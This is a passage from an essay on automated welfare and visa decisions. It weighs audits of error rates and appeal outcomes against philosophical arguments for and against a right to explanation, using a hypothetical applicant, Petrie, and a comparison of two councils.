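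Regular audits of random samples can catch that kind of decline. In the United States food assistance programme, state officials re-examine a random sample of cases each month, federal reviewers check part of their work, and the government publishes the result. In the 2024 fiscal year the payment error rate was 10.93 per cent, of which 1.67 points were underpayments. That rate covers only households that received something, so it leaves out families wrongly refused all help. A separate measure covers refusals and terminations, but it also counts procedural faults such as a defective notice, so it is not a rate of wrong refusals.

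Small samples can also miss errors that affect a small group. If Petrie's council audited 100 of its 1,000 applications at random, it would pick about ten people with irregular earnings. The system is wrong about a quarter of such people, but an audit of ten would find no errors about one time in 18. The council would do better to check all 100 applicants with irregular earnings. The auditor would also have to phone them, because one who only reread the bank statements would agree with Petrie's score.

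Who runs an audit matters as much as how it is run. For nearly 15 years the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, had a team of lawyers check a random 5 per cent of its draft decisions. Ho and colleagues studied nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or won. The Board also used the programme to report its own accuracy, so catching more errors made its figures look worse. The researchers concluded that the programme was ineffective largely by design.

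Reversal rates on appeal are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Few people appeal. About 4,000 Arkansans faced cuts, according to an estimate in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, and Legal Aid had heard from about 175. Those who do appeal may meet a reviewer who cannot help. When Idaho introduced a similar formula, hearing officers said they lacked the authority and expertise to question its result. A successful appeal also leaves the algorithm unchanged for the next person, as Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out.

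In South Africa, the challengers say, 99 per cent of appeals failed. That rate does not show that the system worked well, because applicants could not submit anything that was not in the original application. The person with the funeral money, for example, could not have produced the funeral bill. The appeal ran the same checks on the same facts and got the same answer. A reversal rate is evidence about errors only if the reviewer can learn something that the first decision-maker did not know.

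Even a diligent auditor cannot tell whether some decisions, such as visa refusals, were right, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have overstayed. The records contain outcomes only for the people the system approved, so a system that refuses far too many can look very accurate. The direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the system would refuse and see what happens. A benefit office could do this for the price of a few payments, but an immigration ministry would have to admit people it had classed as risks, and its officials would have to explain that to a minister if one overstayed.

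## Are explanations owed even when they prove nothing about reliability?

A council that audited its refusals well could publish its error rates and stop explaining individual decisions. The evidence so far suggests this might prevent more wrong refusals than better refusal letters would. Many philosophers think the council would still owe Petrie its reasons, much as it might owe her a hearing that could not change the result. They disagree about why, and their accounts call for quite different explanations to her.

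### Knowing the rules well enough to use them

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, grounds the right in "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their interests to an institution and to plan around its rules. The argument has four steps:

1. People cannot avoid some powerful institutions, such as courts and benefit offices. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if the people subject to them can influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected.
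2. Institutions threaten those abilities when outsiders cannot tell how they decide, whether the cause is software or ordinary bureaucracy.
3. People need explanations to use those abilities, and other information is not a good enough substitute.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

The case of Kyle Behm tests the third step. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to a federal agency. The family was able to complain with little evidence and no explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most rejected applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know from a "red" score that anything was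 wrong.

Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. Institutions should state their rules in plain terms, give the main reasons for them, and tell people what generally helps them to meet the rules. Experts should help people use this information, free of charge. When Indiana automated its welfare system, for example, people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ring, who might have told them which form lacked a signature. Petrie's council would have to tell her that irregular cash deposits raise an applicant's score and why it thinks they matter, but it would not have to tell her how many points her own five deposits added.

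None of this obliges the council to publish an error rate. But if it writes that deposits count toward the score because people who receive them misreport more often, it is making a factual claim, and Vredenburgh requires explanations to be true. An honest explanation of why it uses the score therefore includes some evidence that the score works.

In 2026 Cordasco and Véliz argued that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. An explanation helps Petrie only if it is true and she can check it. Both conditions are easy to meet when an institution sets its criteria in advance, as with an income limit. When it has to discover what predicts an outcome, they argue, meeting both conditions makes decisions less accurate, whether people or AI systems make them. They accept that legality, fairness or trust can sometimes still require a full explanation. Petrie's council could avoid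 much of this conflict between explanation and accuracy by using the score only to choose whom to telephone, and refusing people only on the criteria in the benefit rules.

### Power that citizens can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that good results alone do not justify an institution's power over people. The institution must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, which Lazar thinks comes from democratic authorisation. Citizens have to be able to find out whether it meets these conditions.

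Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer draw to appoint 100 litter constables and keeps no record of it. The next day none of them can prove they are entitled to fine anyone. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them authority, even though the draw took place exactly as the residents had agreed.

On this view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, including people whom the system has never refused. They need not explain every decision as they make it, but they must be able to explain the system to a reasonably competent citizen. They must disclose which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. Lazar also wants them to say whether an equally good model would have produced very different results, so a council would have to disclose how often its models disagreed, though not explain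 the mathematics inside them.

Vredenburgh and Lazar both cite Robodebt, where knowing the averaging rule was enough to see what was wrong with it. Petrie's score is a harder case, because knowing that deposits count against people isn't enough to tell whether they should.

Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, place the duty earlier, while the institution is still deciding. They argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, both in handling evidence and in acting on it, and that the use of automated systems sometimes violates this duty. The evidential part concerns whether decision-makers are accurate, ignore available evidence, or rely on evidence that is morally off limits. If a telephone call would have settled the question about the deposits and the council never made it, the council arguably ignored available evidence, and no letter could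 put that right. This account seems to require an explanation that the council can use before it decides, because the council cannot know whether it has considered Petrie properly unless it knows what its software takes into account.

### Institutions that work without explaining themselves

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations that defenders of the right want. Suppose a bank tells someone that it refused her a mortgage partly because she lacked a long history of loans. She may still want to know why that mattered. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might just go with being well off, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. To answer her, the bank has to give its reason for considering loan history, as well as tell her that it contributed to the refusal.

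Taylor sees three problems with a right to explanation. First, experts disagree about whether anyone can reliably identify which factors made the difference in a complex system's decision. Second, software has no reasons of its own to give. Third, a serious right to explanation would subject banks, hospitals and governments to far more scrutiny than their actuaries and managers ever faced. Taylor therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, critics can condemn it without finding out why. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well this would protect people's ability to run their own lives.

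The second problem is less serious for governments than for software. The council has reasons for counting cash deposits even if its model has none. Taylor answers that institutions often keep their reasons secret too, but citizens can change that in a public body.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject such a right in most cases, whether the explanation would cover a single bureaucratic decision or a whole system. They argue that the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of securing goods that people could get by other means. They also think it unjustified to demand more of automated decisions than of similar policies based on social or natural science. If a flood agency uses a computer model to decide which streets to evacuate, residents want the forecasts to be good, and few would feel wronged because nobody had explained the model to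 them.

Similarly, patients sensibly take drugs that work for unknown reasons. Lazar answers that medicine has three advantages: trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. A benefit office has these advantages only in part. An auditor can find out whether an applicant had undeclared wages, but the council saves money by refusing her, so its interests conflict with hers in a way that the flood agency's do not.

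Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, though they consider such cases too rare to support a right to explanation. These cases may be fairly common in benefit offices, because applicants often know facts that no database holds. But the people who sued in Arkansas and Australia already knew something was wrong, and lacked someone with the power to fix it.

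Explanations may also be useless to the people who receive them. Huang and Grote report a 2025 argument by Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo that interpreting algorithmic explanations takes a combination of statistical literacy and expert knowledge that institutions cannot expect of ordinary people. On this view the public should leave the checking to experts, as it does in science.

Huang and Grote answer that counterfactuals are much easier to follow, since children between about five and twelve learn to reason about what might have happened. The British credit-card experiment suggests that both sides are partly right, because people were good at spotting a false record but poor at judging a refusal that followed an odd rule. Vredenburgh's free experts would help people judge such a rule. Critics could reply that if people need experts to understand decisions, auditors might as well do this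 for everyone at once. But an adviser acts for Petrie and can hear about her sister, whom an auditor of a thousand files may never hear about.

### A double standard for machines

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque software overestimate how transparent people are. Officials explain decisions by citing their reasons, and nobody asks them to describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues argued that software should not have to meet a higher standard.

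The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson produced the best-known evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In a study they described in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 per cent preferred the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

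Critics doubt that the stocking study shows that much. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that shoppers may have compared the pairs in sequence, preferring each new pair if it seemed no worse than the previous one. In that case, a shopper who said that her pair seemed better reported her reason correctly, and the pair's position affected only the order in which she looked. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are fairly good at reporting thoughts they are having or have just had, and much worse at explaining themselves later. That is another reason to prefer notes from the day of the decision to a later letter.

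Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gives a different reply, which holds even if people do not always know why they acted. Someone who states a reason tends to hold herself to it. A caseworker who tells Petrie that she was refused because of unexplained deposits will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant with unexplained deposits the same way. Software that generates a reason afterwards does not change how the model scores anyone. The same habit can entrench a bad reason, as the research on accountability found when people had already committed themselves.

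Lazar thinks the comparison with private thoughts is mostly irrelevant. An institution can explain which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had authority to decide without knowing anyone's inner motives, and it can do the same when it uses software. Zerilli and colleagues therefore argue well against demanding a full account of a model's workings, but their case against demanding the rule and the evidence is weak. There is also some reason to ask more of software, because a supplier's design choice can affect decisions in dozens of places, while one caseworker's prejudice affects her own files.

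### A true letter that misleads

Some people defend explanations on grounds of dignity. An institution that gives a person the reasons for a decision about her treats her as someone who can understand and answer them, whether or not this makes its decisions more accurate.

Suppose the council correctly tells her that five irregular deposits pushed her score over the cut-off. It also knows that its software is wrong about one in four people with irregular earnings, but doesn't tell her. She assumes that such a precise answer must rest on good evidence, so she doesn't ask for a review. The letter is true, but the council has appealed to her judgement while withholding the fact she most needed to use it. She may feel respected, as the plaintiff who told her story in the empty courtroom probably did, but a duty to respect her requires more than that feeling.

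The council could remedy this by adding one sentence with the error rate for people like her. If it has never measured the rate, it is not hiding it, but a precise letter still makes the council seem more confident than it has grounds to be. It could admit that nobody has checked. Some readers will still trust the decision too much, as the credit-card participants did when they accepted many wrong refusals after a warning that the algorithm could make mistakes. In that case the council has probably been honest with Petrie, but it is still using a poor system to decide whether she gets help with her rent.

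### Two councils

Imagine two councils that each handle 1,000 applications. The first uses software that wrongly refuses 30 people, and gives them no explanation. The second wrongly refuses 100, but it writes faithful, clear letters, and an independent reviewer reverses 60 of those refusals. The first ends with 30 wrong refusals and the second with 40. The second has also made 60 people wait for money they needed and prove their case. The accounts seem to imply the following verdicts.

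| Account | Accurate system that explains nothing | Inaccurate system that explains itself well |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | Wrongs applicants, who cannot plan or object | Respects the right to explanation, though applicants may have other complaints |
| Lazar | Wrongs all citizens, who cannot check how the council uses its power | Gives citizens what they need to object to the system |
| Behrends and colleagues | May be acceptable if the council itself understands what the system considers | Fails applicants by judging them on poor evidence |
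| Taylor | Acceptable if its outcomes are fair | Unacceptable |

Much depends on whether the first council, which explains nothing, also keeps its audits secret. If it does, only the council knows that it makes 30 mistakes. Taylor could not then judge its outcomes, and Lazar argues that people who know nothing about a process must assume a substantial chance that it is unreliable. If the council publishes independent audits, broken down by group, that worry largely disappears, as reliabilists would expect. The 30 people can still complain that they have no idea what to dispute.

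This is a good reason to think that institutions owe both reasons to the person and proof of reliability to the public. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, observed that the debate had focused on explanations to the people affected, and that some scholars wanted more attention to public accountability. Meeting one duty does not meet the other. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) raises the possibility of a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the people who receive it misreported, but Petrie could still be one of the honest applicants with a 74. If the council had proved to the public that its scores were well calibrated, she would still have had no way to show that she was honest.

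Separating the duties also helps with the objection that explanations let people cheat. Lazar suggests giving sensitive details to citizens' representatives in a secure setting, as armed forces might do. Auditors could see how the council weighs cash deposits, while Petrie would learn only that they counted against her. But an audit on the council's website does little for an applicant who never sees it, so her letter should include the part that concerns people like her.

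A council that cannot afford both reliability and explanations should probably put reliability first. It can usually add reasons to an accurate system, if only by rerunning cases with altered inputs, but Amsterdam worked carefully on its model and still could not make it better than its caseworkers. The second council should stop using its software to refuse people until the software works. The first could keep using its software while it improved its letters, provided that the 30 people could reach someone with the authority to hear them and reverse the refusal.
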